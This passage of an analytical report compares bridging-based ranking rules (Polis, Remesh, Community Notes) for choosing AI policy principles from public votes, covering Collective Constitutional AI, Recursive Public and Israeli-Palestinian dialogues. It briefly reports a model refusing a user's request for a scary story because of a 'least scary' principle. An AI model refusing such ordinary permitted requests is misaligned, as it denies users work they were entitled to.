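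Blair and colleagues find it peculiar that the product of the groups' agreement rates ignores the sizes of the groups, but they also give a clearer rationale for using it than its designers do. With two fixed groups, ranking statements by this product is the same as ranking them by the number of pairs of supporters who come from different groups, where each pair is a connection across the divide.

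Their example has groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement with 60 supporters. If 60% of each group agrees, there are 42 × 18 = 756 pairs of supporters from different groups, and the product of the two agreement rates is 0.36. If 30 people in each group agree, there are 900 pairs and the product is 0.43. The product is higher in the second case, where everyone in the small group agrees but only 43% of the large one does. This makes sense if the aim is to count connections, but it is harder to call the result a consensus when most of the larger group has not agreed.

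Blair and colleagues propose keeping the count of pairs and dropping the clustering. Their alternative divides the participants by each statement in turn, into those who approve of it and those who don't, and averages the number of connections over all these divisions. This avoids relying on a single division, which can give badly wrong results. When they applied the Polis method to approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, it ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th out of 12, although 47% of the voters approved of him. The top-ranked candidate, Arlette Laguiller, had fewer supporters, and their other views were less varied.

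They also hid some of the votes from this election and the one in 2002 to see whether the rankings would hold. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably when fewer than half of the votes remained. With very few votes, chosen the way Polis chooses which statements to show, it tended to reverse the original order. This is worrying because the median Polis dataset in the public collection they used contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

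The test is probably too harsh, though. The ballots had only 12 and 16 candidates, and the researchers' version of Polis keeps the minimum of seven votes per person. With 15% of the votes left, the average voter would have about two, and the method would discard almost everyone before forming groups. In a Polis conversation with 200 statements, 15% would be 30 votes each.

An arbitrary formula matters more when a project uses the score as a cutoff than when people browse the ranked statements, because a cutoff discards every statement below it, while a reader can still notice a good statement in tenth place. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that people should use such tools as compasses for exploring opinion and not to make binding decisions. Small and colleagues describe a similar use, in which readers of a Polis report sort the statements by group-informed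 consensus to look for common ground.

### A chatbot constitution from Polis votes

The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the score as a cutoff when they trained a language model on principles from the public. They used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They accepted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

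Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add statements. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and requests that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, leaving 275 statements. Polis's method then identified two opinion groups.

The team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and took them from the top until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. Matching that number kept the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk of problems in training. The lowest score it accepted was 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with 85% agreement in each, and it needed at least about 72% in each. With five groups, the same cutoff would have required about 94% in each, so another project couldn't simply copy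 the number. The median score was 0.70, so a little under half of the statements passed.

Some statements failed because few people agreed with them, including that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, that it should not give advice, and that its training should not include principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others failed because the groups disagreed on whether the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and whether it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both of these statements came from the team's own seed statements, which deliberately included controversial ideas.

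The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing a constitution of 75 principles. One principle is to encourage the common good, and another is to respect human autonomy. Each group could accept both because neither specifies what the model should do when they conflict. The Polis results still show this disagreement, but nothing in the constitution indicates it to the model.

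Many of the principles are also very general, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no evidence that vague wording helps a statement pass. In four Polis datasets, ambiguous statements did no better across groups than clear ones and sometimes did worse. But a clear statement, such as that a chatbot should be friendly, can still be too obvious to settle anything.

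Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two performed about equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This suggests that a constitution drawn from public votes can work. But the team did not train a third model on the statements with the highest overall agreement, so the results don't show that the product was the right way to choose the principles.

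A principle can pass the vote and still have odd effects. For example, the public constitution includes a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". When a tester asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who voted for the principle may not have meant it to rule out scary stories that users request.

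### How Recursive Public drew up its recommendations

Recursive Public, the OpenAI grant team that used Polis, relied less on Polis's opinion groups. The team came from the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212.

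The international participants first discussed what the priorities for governing AI should be. They voted on 389 statements, of which 307 had at least 70% agreement. Because the question was so broad, the Polis map did not separate people into very distinct groups. The team therefore added Talk to the City, which uses language models to group the statements by meaning.

The team kept a statement if it had more than five votes and at least 75% of voters gave the same answer. This left 250 statements, which the tool sorted into topics and an analyst interpreted. The rule also kept statements that most voters rejected, such as support for a world government, which group-informed consensus would have ranked near the bottom. However, the rule did not check agreement within each opinion group, so a statement could pass even if a group that cast a quarter of the votes unanimously rejected it.

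In these results, the team found broad agreement on digital rights, the power of AI companies and the environmental effects of AI. Its proposed priorities included legislation to make the use of AI transparent (75 people agreed and 6 disagreed) and a role for civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation (83 agreed and 4 disagreed). Geopolitics, security and international governance were more divisive.

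Agreement was much rarer when the youth group considered the specific question of whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should change with the local culture. Only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Analysts found that about half of the participants favored universal principles and half favored local adaptation. The team also gave the results to Anthropic's model Claude, which summarized the main positions and suggested ways forward, including basing core principles on international human rights law and using cultural expertise to apply them locally. This is a reasonable compromise, but Claude proposed it after the voting, so the Polis results don't show whether either side would accept it.

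After the online vote, about 40 people in Taiwan met in person to discuss a similar question. Most agreed that users should be able to switch between versions of an answer, but the group remained divided over whether an AI should adapt its answers to local norms.

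## The same votes ranked under each rule

Total approval, lowest-segment agreement and group-informed consensus can each rank a different statement first from the same votes. They differ in how much extra support in one group makes up for lost support in another. In 2024, Konya and colleagues used two bridging rules side by side in dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, because they feared that a single rule would miss statements both sides could accept.

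### One example, three winners

Suppose that 60% of participants belong to camp A and 40% to camp B, and that everyone votes on three statements. The camps serve as the segments for lowest-segment agreement and as the opinion groups for group-informed consensus. The product column leaves out the imaginary votes that Polis adds, which have little effect in large groups. The last column is a rough stand-in for the intercept of a factor model.

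| Statement | Camp A | Camp B | Total approval | Lowest share | Product | Average of the two camps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 79.0% | 55% | 0.523 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 72% | 73.8% | 72% | 0.540 | 73.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 62% | 78.8% | 62% | 0.558 | 76.0% |

Statement 2 has almost equal support in both camps. Statement 3 has 15 points more support than statement 2 in camp A and 10 points less in camp B. Camp B has the lower share for every statement, so lowest-segment agreement uses only camp B's shares and ranks statement 2 first.

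The product depends on the proportional change in each camp's share. Moving from statement 2 to statement 3 multiplies camp A's share by 1.20 and camp B's by 0.86, so the product rises by 3% (1.20 × 0.86 ≈ 1.03). Moving from statement 3 to statement 1 adds only 5 points in camp A and loses another 7 in camp B. This multiplies the shares by 1.06 and 0.89, so the product falls by 6%. Statement 3 therefore has the highest product.

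Total approval gives camp A more weight because it has more members. Statement 1 scores 5 points higher than statement 3 in camp A, which is 60% of the participants, and 7 points lower in camp B, which is the other 40%. It therefore gains 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 points and loses 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points, for a lead of 0.2 points. If camp A made up less than about 58% of the participants, statement 3 would lead instead.

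The result for a factor model is approximate. The intercept is roughly the model's estimate of how a rater at zero on the axis would respond. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a study of Community Notes ratings, describes zero as the "neutral midpoint". If zero lies exactly halfway between the camps, and the penalties do not otherwise distort the fit, the intercepts rank the statements by the simple average of the two camps' shares, which puts Statement 3 first with 76%.

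But zero doesn't have to be halfway between the camps. Adding the same amount to every user's factor changes no predictions if the items' intercepts change to compensate, so the penalties determine where zero falls. With squared penalties, as on X, the penalty on user factors pulls zero toward the average position of all users, which is closer to the larger camp. If zero were at that average, camp A's share would have a weight of 60%, and the intercepts would rank the statements as total approval does. Statement 3 wins if camp A's weight is between 40% and about 58%, statement 1 wins above that range, and statement 2 wins below it.

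Aligned would accept none of the three, because Energize AI required at least 80% support among all of a guideline's raters. The intercept test would probably exclude them too, because their average support is 77% and, by the earlier calculation, a guideline on such a platform needs about 92%. If Aligned's model were fitted to only these three statements, its penalties would leave every factor at zero, so its intercepts would rank statement 1 first rather than statement 3.

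The rules often differ less than they do in this example. In four Polis datasets, each with two opinion groups, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that the lower of the two groups' agreement rates closely tracked the product of the two rates. The choice of rule matters most when several statements have similar overall support but different gaps between the groups, as they do here.

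### Four design choices

The rules differ in where the groups come from, how they combine the groups' opinions, whether group size counts, and whether they produce a ranking or a decision.

| | Lowest-segment agreement on Remesh | Group-informed consensus on Polis | Factor model on Aligned and X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | Segments set in advance | Two to five opinion groups learned from votes | An axis learned from votes |
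| Score | Minimum | Product | Intercept |
| Effect of group size | None, apart from noise | Small, through the imaginary votes | Can move the zero point; on Aligned, also affects the 80% floor |
| Output | Ranking | Ranking, unless organizers add a cutoff | Accept or reject; X also leaves notes undecided |
| Divide that matters | Whichever ones the organizers measured | The one between the main clusters of voters | The strongest single line of disagreement |

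Setting groups in advance assumes that the organizers already know which divide matters. If they grouped participants by age instead, and every age band contained the same mix of camps, lowest-segment agreement would choose statement 1, as a plain count does.

Even a real divide may be the wrong one to organize a discussion around. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical forum for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that appeal to both groups are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. Bridging would rank posts about him at the top, although most fans have other interests.

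Learning the groups from votes means the organizers don't have to guess them, but it assumes the divide that best explains the votes is the one worth bridging. There may also be no real divide. Revel and Pénigaud warn that the Community Notes method appears to spread people into polarized positions even when the votes contain no polarization.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested for this problem on X by shuffling the ratings at random and fitting a two-factor model. The model still found two axes of equal size, but it predicted held-out ratings no better than a model with no factors. With the real ratings, a single factor reduced the typical prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309, on a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1. The main axis on X is therefore more than an artifact of the method. Energize AI could have run the same check on Aligned's ratings.

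Andreou and Sirivianos also found that adding a second factor reduced the error further, to 0.290, while a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Wojcik and colleagues had seen little benefit from a second factor in Twitter's early data, but they had far fewer ratings. X still uses one factor in each of its models, which its documentation says is to avoid overfitting.

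Publication rates differed along the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided them least over institutions and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the axis to the model would not by itself change this, because the notes that split raters over institutions had low intercepts whether the model used one factor or two. Some of these notes may have been less helpful. Designers would still have to decide which divides a note must bridge. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than X's present rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be more lenient.

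A design can also use both kinds of group. In the social media platform that Weyl and colleagues propose, a community can be made up of people who chose to affiliate with it or people whose attitudes cluster together. Using both makes it less likely that an important divide goes unnoticed, but adding more groups makes a strict minimum harder to satisfy.

The minimum, product and intercept differ in how far a gain in one group can offset a loss in another. The minimum suits agreements that any group can leave, since strong support from the others won't stop it from leaving. The intercept resembles a simple average when zero lies halfway between the groups, and an average lets a point gained in one group offset a point lost in the other. The product falls between the minimum and the average, because each point lost is a larger proportion of the share in the group with less support.

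Whether group size should count depends on whether the aim is to give equal influence to each person or to each side. Under Aligned's floor, each rating has equal weight. If the camps rated in proportion to their sizes, a guideline with 79% agreement in both camps would fail the floor, but one with 100% in camp A and 51% in camp B would pass it with 80.4% overall. An intermediate option is to weight groups by the square root of their size, which Konya and colleagues included in the weighted formula in their 2023 report. This would give camp A a weight of 55%, and statement 3 would win.

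A ranking always puts some statement first, even if few people support it. Revel and Pénigaud describe 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with complete agreement inside each party. One Republican and one Democrat also agree with each other on a couple of issues that nobody else supports. A statement on one of those issues has 1% agreement in each party, so lowest-segment agreement ranks it above a position with 100% in one party and none in the other. The imaginary votes that Polis adds reverse the order, giving the single-party position 0.0097 and the other statement 0.0004. Neither statement is common ground, and requiring a minimum level of support would exclude both.

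Cutoffs prevent such results, but the choice of cutoff needs its own justification. The lowest score in the public constitution that Anthropic tested was 0.723, and that level depended on how many principles the team wanted. All three statements in the example score below it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* describes a middle category in Community Notes. The core model marks a note as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and puts it in the middle category, pending more ratings, if the intercept is higher but still too low for the note to be shown. For rules about AI behavior, organizers could use a middle category for statements to rewrite, since one that narrowly misses the cutoff may need only a change of wording.

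### Two rules in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues ran a series of collective dialogues with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organizations. Around 138 people took part, according to the published version of the paper. The war in Gaza was under way, trust was low even among peacebuilders, and many people doubted that a joint conversation would find anything worth agreeing on.

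The organizers first had to decide how many sides there were. Dividing participants into Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalizing Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either, so the organizers treated them as a third side, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. This choice can change any score based on the minimum agreement across sides. Suppose 40% of a small side agrees with a statement and the organizers merge it with a side three times as large, where 90% agree. The merged group has 78% agreement, which mostly hides the smaller side's objection. If the smaller side is kept separate, the score is 40%.

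Each side held its own dialogue before the joint one, as ALLMEP's *Research, Surveys & Polls* also describes. The organizers asked Israeli Jews to go first because of the imbalance of power, since the first group would have to take part without any sign of goodwill from the other. Participants named "red lines", meaning actions they would not take themselves and actions they would not accept from the other side. For each of the top three actions that Israeli Jews would not accept, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza had named a related action that they would not take, and the same was true in reverse. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said that talk of deporting Palestinians crossed a red line. The organizers shared these results with everyone to build trust before the joint dialogue.

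About 120 people took part in the joint phase, in Hebrew, Arabic or English, with live machine translation. After Remesh predicted the missing votes, the team listed the statements for which agreement exceeded a threshold in every segment. The segments could include groups by age, gender and religiosity as well as the three sides, so one bad prediction about a small segment could eliminate a good statement. In the invented example, if the model wrongly predicted that only 40% of young people agreed with statement 2, the statement would fall from first place to last, even though both camps like it.

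The team therefore made a second list with a version of the Community Notes model, which needs no demographic segments, and fitted the model to the votes people had actually cast. They kept statements within a set distance of an ideal point with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 2. A slightly one-sided statement could still qualify if its intercept was high enough.

The team kept every statement on either list. If a statement had needed to be on both, an error in either method could have excluded it, and later steps could not have brought it back. Keeping both lists probably let in more weak statements, but several later steps could remove them. A language model extracted the distinct ideas and drafted a clear version of each. Language experts compared the drafts with the original statements, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. Every participant then voted on every remaining statement.

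The table shows the final votes on two topics. The lowest agreement is the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed within whichever of the three sides agreed least. The other two columns come from a separate vote in which participants ranked the statements on each topic.

| Topic | Statement (shortened) | Lowest agreement | Priority score | Runoff place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demands to world leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
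| | Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
| | International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
| | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |
| Messages to residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 | 1 |
| | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 | 2 |
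| | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 | 3 |
| | Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 | 4 |
| | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 | 5 |

Every statement had at least 84% agreement on every side. Konya and colleagues combined the demands into a joint letter, and ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) said the network would take them to the international community.

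These votes show that the participants shared some demands, but not which ranking rule was responsible for identifying them. The project was a case study, and nobody ran the same dialogue with only one of the lists, or with total approval, for comparison. The published results also don't separate the statements that each list contributed. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, who were more likely than the wider public to agree with one another. ALLMEP has since begun holding dialogues and polls with representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, according to its *AI Pulse*.

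Konya and colleagues suspect that methods based only on agreement favor bland or abstract statements over ones specific enough for a peace agreement. The results partly fit this concern, since the demand to end occupation and settlement expansion is among the most concrete and had the lowest agreement. But vagueness may not help a statement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also examined British discussion groups that used the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. The more ambiguous drafts got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and did not win over people who were initially opposed.

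The ranking votes add information that agreement leaves out. The priority score, or Dowdall score, gives a statement one point for a first place, half a point for a second place, a third of a point for a third place, and so on. The team averaged the points within each side and then across the three sides. In the runoff, the team repeatedly removed the statement with the smallest share of first places, again averaged across sides. Both methods give the sides equal power. Suppose one side had 60 participants and the other two had 30 each, and everyone on the largest side but no one else ranked a statement first. That statement would have 50% of first places in a plain count but 33% when averaged across sides.

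The priorities differ from the agreement figures. The ceasefire demand had about the same agreement as the other four demands, but its priority score was more than twice any of theirs. The message about occupation had the lowest agreement in the table, yet it finished second in the runoff and close to the top on priority score. If ALLMEP had chosen a single message by lowest-segment agreement, it would have chosen self-determination, which came fourth in both priority counts.

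The two ways of counting priorities also produce different rankings. Recognizing both sides' trauma came second among the demands in the runoff but had the lowest priority score. The runoff favors statements that some people put first, while the score also counts second and third places. Participants ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them, so even these figures measure only relative agreement, not how much any statement mattered to each person.

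## What the rules do with a small group's intense views

Under bridging-based ranking, a small group that strongly opposes a rule can block it or have almost no effect on its score, depending on whether the ranking treats the members as a group. How strongly they feel doesn't determine the outcome. Being able to block other people's proposals also doesn't help a group pass its own.

### Dahl's intensity problem

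Majority rule gives the same weight to a person who barely cares and a person whose life the decision will change. The American political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this problem of intensity, or how much people care about an outcome, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his example of a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large that strongly prefers another. Dahl thought that even people who usually accept majority rule might find it intolerable in such a case.

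Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is too tired for bridge or a film, can't bear any more music, and wants only to sit and chat. Some theorists would let him have his way, since the others give up little and the group avoids a quarrel. The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, agreed that letting a lukewarm bare majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. But he called the terms of such a case artificial and thought it would not arise except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win just because it is intense, but they also fault simple majority rule for being unstable and for winning less cooperation than it could.

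Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of study notes on Dahl's book, quotes his conclusion that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." People often defend giving every US state two senators, and letting judges strike down laws, as protection for minorities that care deeply, but Dahl found that neither solves the problem. The Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly about an issue. Bridging rules have a similar weakness because they give extra influence to people who form a separate segment or opinion group, even though those people may hardly care.

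### What the votes record

An agreement vote records only which side a person takes. Someone who finds a rule slightly annoying and someone who can't accept it in good conscience both vote "disagree". Kendall and Carey make the same point about opinion polls, and they doubt that asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" solves the problem. One difficulty is that people can answer "strongly" to every question without giving anything up. Inclusive.AI, another of the OpenAI grant teams, instead gave participants voting tokens to distribute across many statements.

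Remesh's pair choices record which of two responses a participant prefers, but not how strongly. They affect lowest-segment agreement only by changing the model's prediction of whether a participant agrees with a response, so the score treats weak and strong preferences alike.

### A 6% group under each rule

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a clause that would have AI assistants discourage every user from fasting. Sixty of them, or 6%, belong to a religion that requires fasts, and all 60 vote against the clause. Of the other 940, 90% approve, so total approval is about 85%.

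If the segments are age bands and the 60 opponents are spread evenly across them, every band has about 85% agreement and the clause ranks high. If the organizers make the religion its own segment, the clause scores zero. The table also includes cases where all the opponents belong to one larger segment. The last column gives the Polis product for two opinion groups with the same membership, without the imaginary votes.

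| Where the 60 opponents are | Lowest-segment agreement | Polis product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly divided among all segments | 85% | 0.72 |
| All in a segment of 500 | 79% | 0.71 |
| All in a segment of 250 | 68% | 0.62 |
| All in a segment of 100 | 36% | 0.32 |
| In a segment of their own | 0% | 0 |

The votes are the same in every row. Under lowest-segment agreement, a rival clause with 80% approval in every segment would lose to this one in the first row and beat it in all the others. Under the product, the rival would score 0.64 and lose in the second row as well.

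A group of this size would not have had its own segment in the final votes on the three 2023 policies. Konya and colleagues set a minimum of 100 people per segment, so a 6% group would have qualified only with about 1,700 voters in total or extra recruitment from the group. About 1,000 people voted. In the first dialogues, where the ranking took place, such a group would have had about 16 members.

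Polis doesn't need data on anyone's religion, but its clustering has to find the group. A person's place on the Polis map depends on their votes on all the statements, so opposing one statement out of 100 barely moves them. If the 60 opponents vote like everyone else on other subjects, Polis will probably scatter them among larger opinion groups. They are more likely to form their own group if they also vote alike on many other statements. Even then, Polis allows no more than five groups and may merge a small one into a larger one. Ovadya pointed out in a 2022 issue report, cited by Ovadya and Thorburn, that the five-group limit affects the consensus score.

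A one-factor model such as Aligned's can represent the group only if the group's disagreement with everyone else is the main disagreement in the ratings. Otherwise, the model treats the 60 disapprovals as noise and bases the intercept on the overall average. At 85% raw support, the clause would meet Aligned's 80% requirement. By the earlier calculation, it would also pass the intercept test if average support on the platform were below about 65%.

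The group may gain nothing even if it defines the main axis. Suppose the 60 disagree with the other 940 on many guidelines, and the model places the two camps at different points. If everyone rates equally often, Aligned's penalty on user factors is smallest when zero lies at the median user, who belongs to the larger camp. The intercept reflects that camp's 90% approval, and the factors account for the smaller camp's opposition. The clause would therefore get a slightly higher intercept than if the model had not separated the camps. X also rejects notes with a large factor, which might stop such a clause. Aligned has no such limit, and its 80% requirement would stop the clause only if the opponents supplied more than about 11% of the ratings.

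A note-taker at the *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* asked whether Aligned adjusted for minority or culturally disadvantaged groups or went "just simple by numbers". The published code contains no adjustment for particular groups.

### Blocking a rule and getting one

Suppose the 60 want a different clause, under which assistants would give no health warnings to users who are fasting for religious reasons. All 60 approve it, as do 40% of the others, so its total approval is about 44%. Lowest-segment agreement is 40% if the group has its own segment and 44% if its members are spread evenly. With two opinion groups, the Polis product is 0.40 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Aligned would reject the clause because its raw support is far below 80%.

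The clause fails everywhere because a minimum can't rise above the lower of the two shares. The group can pull a score down to zero, but its unanimous support can't raise one above the 40% that everyone else gives. Total approval helps the group slightly more, since each of the 60 votes adds to the sum. The power to block may be enough for a minority that wants the majority to leave it alone, but a minority that needs the assistant to do something for it has to persuade other people.

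Participants can still encounter a view that ranks low. Polis displays each group's distinctive statements, which the Computational Democracy Project says helps people understand the positions of those who think differently. Remesh shows the moderator a varied set of responses. But Konya and colleagues based the draft clauses only on the top-ranked responses, so an unpopular view could come up during the dialogue but be missing from the draft.

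Revel and colleagues similarly worry that diverse approval in comment sections could favor moderate comments and leave people with more ideological views unrepresented. Hafid and colleagues warn that selecting for consensus can flatten conflicting preferences and erase minority voices.

### The participants who opposed restrictions

OpenAI reports a real case of this problem in its account of the grant program. Every session run by the Collective Dialogues team included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong, "no matter what", to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI says that because the group was small, majority voting led to outcomes its members strongly disagreed with.

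OpenAI doesn't give the group's size, but the vote on the wars and conflicts policy suggests an upper limit. The ban on fabricated news had 91% support, and the limit on arguments for violence had 88%. If the group opposed every restriction of this kind, it made up at most 9% of the voters. This limit is rough, because some members may have supported the ban if they didn't think of fabricating news as answering a question.

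Majority voting is also an incomplete explanation, because the team had already used bridging to choose the responses behind each draft. The final vote measured support for clauses already in the policy. The ranking probably failed to protect the group because opponents of restrictions belonged to many demographic segments. If so, applying lowest-segment agreement to the final vote would have changed little, since a clause with 91% support overall and evenly spread opponents has about 91% support in every segment.

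Sorting voters into opinion groups might have changed the policy. The dialogues asked what an assistant should do, so people who opposed all restrictions could have rejected many of the same responses, and Polis might have identified them as a group. Any restriction they all rejected would then have scored close to zero. The policy could have kept its clauses about sources and balance but lost the limits that about nine in ten voters wanted on fabricated news and arguments for violence. The opponents might still not have got an unrestricted assistant, because OpenAI could have imposed the same limits itself.

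### The case for looking for common ground

Defenders of bridging can reply that it isn't meant to settle every conflict, and Ovadya and Thorburn regard some conflict as valuable. Konya and colleagues modeled their approach on peace negotiations, where common ground gives the parties a basis for dealing with harder issues.

They add that final peace agreements often include trade-offs as well as points of consensus. Trade-offs are one way intensity can affect a negotiation, because each side can give up something it cares little about for something it cares about a lot. A ranking that scores each clause separately can't produce such an exchange, though it can give the facilitators a starting point for one.

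Bridging also restrains large camps. If 70% of voters want a clause and the other 30% reject it, the clause wins a majority vote but gets a bridging score of zero when the two camps are the segments. The larger camp then has a reason to look for wording the smaller one can accept.

Ranking by lowest-segment agreement can help an intense minority when the majority has only a mild preference, because people who don't care much will often accept more than one option. Suppose someone revises the clause on fasting so that assistants discourage it in general but help users observe religious fasts safely. All 60 members of the religious group approve the revision, as do 80% of the others. Its total approval is 81%, so it loses to the original clause in a plain count. But if the group has its own segment, the revision wins because its lowest segment approval is 80%, while the original's is zero.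 The minority avoids a rule it finds intolerable, and most of the majority still gets one it finds acceptable. Simple agreement votes are enough for this, provided that somebody writes the revision and the group counts as a segment in the ranking.

Konya and colleagues also suggest that organizers could use bridging only during deliberation, to show participants common ground they may not have known about, and then choose the final clauses by approval count. This would remove both the small group's veto and its protection. The original clause on fasting would beat the revision by 85% to 81% unless the discussion changed some votes.

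The hardest cases are those where no revision satisfies both sides, and Konya and colleagues list their method's focus on consensus as a limitation for this reason. AI developers often can't leave these cases open, since an assistant asked a sensitive question must either answer it in some form or decline. If a policy omits the subject because no clause scored well, the assistant follows the company's existing rules.

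### Does bridging favor bland statements?

Each detail in a proposal may give someone a reason to disagree, and an agreement score doesn't reflect how much the proposal would matter to its supporters. Statements that are easy to accept therefore have an advantage over specific demands.

Clyde (2022) objects more broadly, in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, that a ranking which optimizes for bridging could soften public debate and silence some views, because it treats pluralism as a problem to solve. Clyde asks, for example, whether climate advocates should have to tone down alarming news. On this view, democracies sometimes need people with extreme positions to move society forward.

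In a report for the Belfer Center (2022), Ovadya replied that no ranking is neutral. A chronological feed, for example, rewards whoever posts most. The same argument applies to policy proposals, since a plain approval count favors the largest camp. Ovadya acknowledged that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism and advocacy, and proposed that representative groups of citizens help choose what platforms reward. These groups would make the choice more legitimate, but they would still have to decide how much a minority's strong objections should count.

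The evidence from policy dialogues is mixed on whether vague clauses are more popular. The clause about updating the policy regularly was popular and decided very little, but the limits on fabricated news and arguments for violence were specific and also popular. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also found no general advantage for vague wording.

Organizers can reduce this problem by asking narrower questions. "Should an assistant help someone plan a religious fast?" is harder to answer with a platitude than "How should an assistant handle health questions?" They could also use lowest-segment agreement only to remove statements that some group rejects, then order the rest by priority. Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders ranked the message with the lowest agreement as one of their highest priorities, which suggests that ordering by priority could change the result.

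### Vetoes and the status quo

A veto protects whatever happens when no proposal passes, which may suit people who already have power. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) summarizes Dahl's view that the minorities a political system protects are too often the rich and powerful. One of his examples was judicial review, because most civil rights cases up to the time of his book had reduced people's liberties rather than expanded them.

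A bridging rule can also protect a small group's financial interest. Suppose the 60 opponents are business owners who pay to have AI assistants recommend their products, and the clause would require assistants to disclose the payments. If the votes are the same as in the fasting example and the owners have their own segment, the clause again scores zero. The votes don't show that one group is defending a religious practice and the other a source of income. To learn that, someone has to read the reasons people give, which Remesh collects as text but lowest-segment agreement doesn't use.

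A veto can also reward stubbornness. A clause's lowest-segment agreement rises only if the segment that likes it least is won over, so a group that refuses every compromise may gain more influence over the wording than one that accepts the first reasonable offer. Ovadya and Thorburn note that some groups may be less willing or able to change than others, for instance because they punish members who engage with outsiders. They also cite arguments that destructive conflict can drive social change, which reducing conflict might therefore limit.

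One reply is that a low score is a veto only if the organizers treat it as one. Facilitators can keep a low-scoring clause and explain why, but this returns the decision to them. The weighted formula in the paper by Konya and colleagues is more systematic, because it lets a small group lower a score without reducing it to zero. The table applies the formula to the clauses on fasting, with the religious group as one segment and everyone else as the other, weighted by population (β = 1). A higher α gives more influence to the less supportive segment.

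| Clause | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage all fasting | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Discourage fasting but help with religious fasts | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Give no warnings about religious fasts | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The revised clause overtakes the original at an α of about 0.6. At α = 1, the group's opposition lets a compromise win if most other people also accept it, but the original clause would still beat an alternative with 75% support in both segments. The clause that only the religious group strongly wants does slightly worse as α rises, because the extra weight goes to the segment that likes it less.

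A moderate α would limit the business owners' power in the same way, since they could no longer reduce the disclosure clause to zero. But the formula uses the same agreement shares as the minimum, so it can't give more weight to a group that cares more. It also works only for groups that the organizers have measured or that software has found in the votes.

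## Measured effects on minorities, and rules that guarantee representation

Bridging rules score each statement separately, so a group may approve of none of the selected statements even if each scored well. Proportional rules from voting theory evaluate the list as a whole and guarantee representation to any large enough group that agrees on something. Revel and colleagues compared the two approaches on Remesh data about US campus protests. Eight comments chosen by bridging left 15% of participants with no comment they approved of, compared with 18% when comments were chosen by total approval. Adding a proportional guarantee to the bridging score lowered the figure to 4%.

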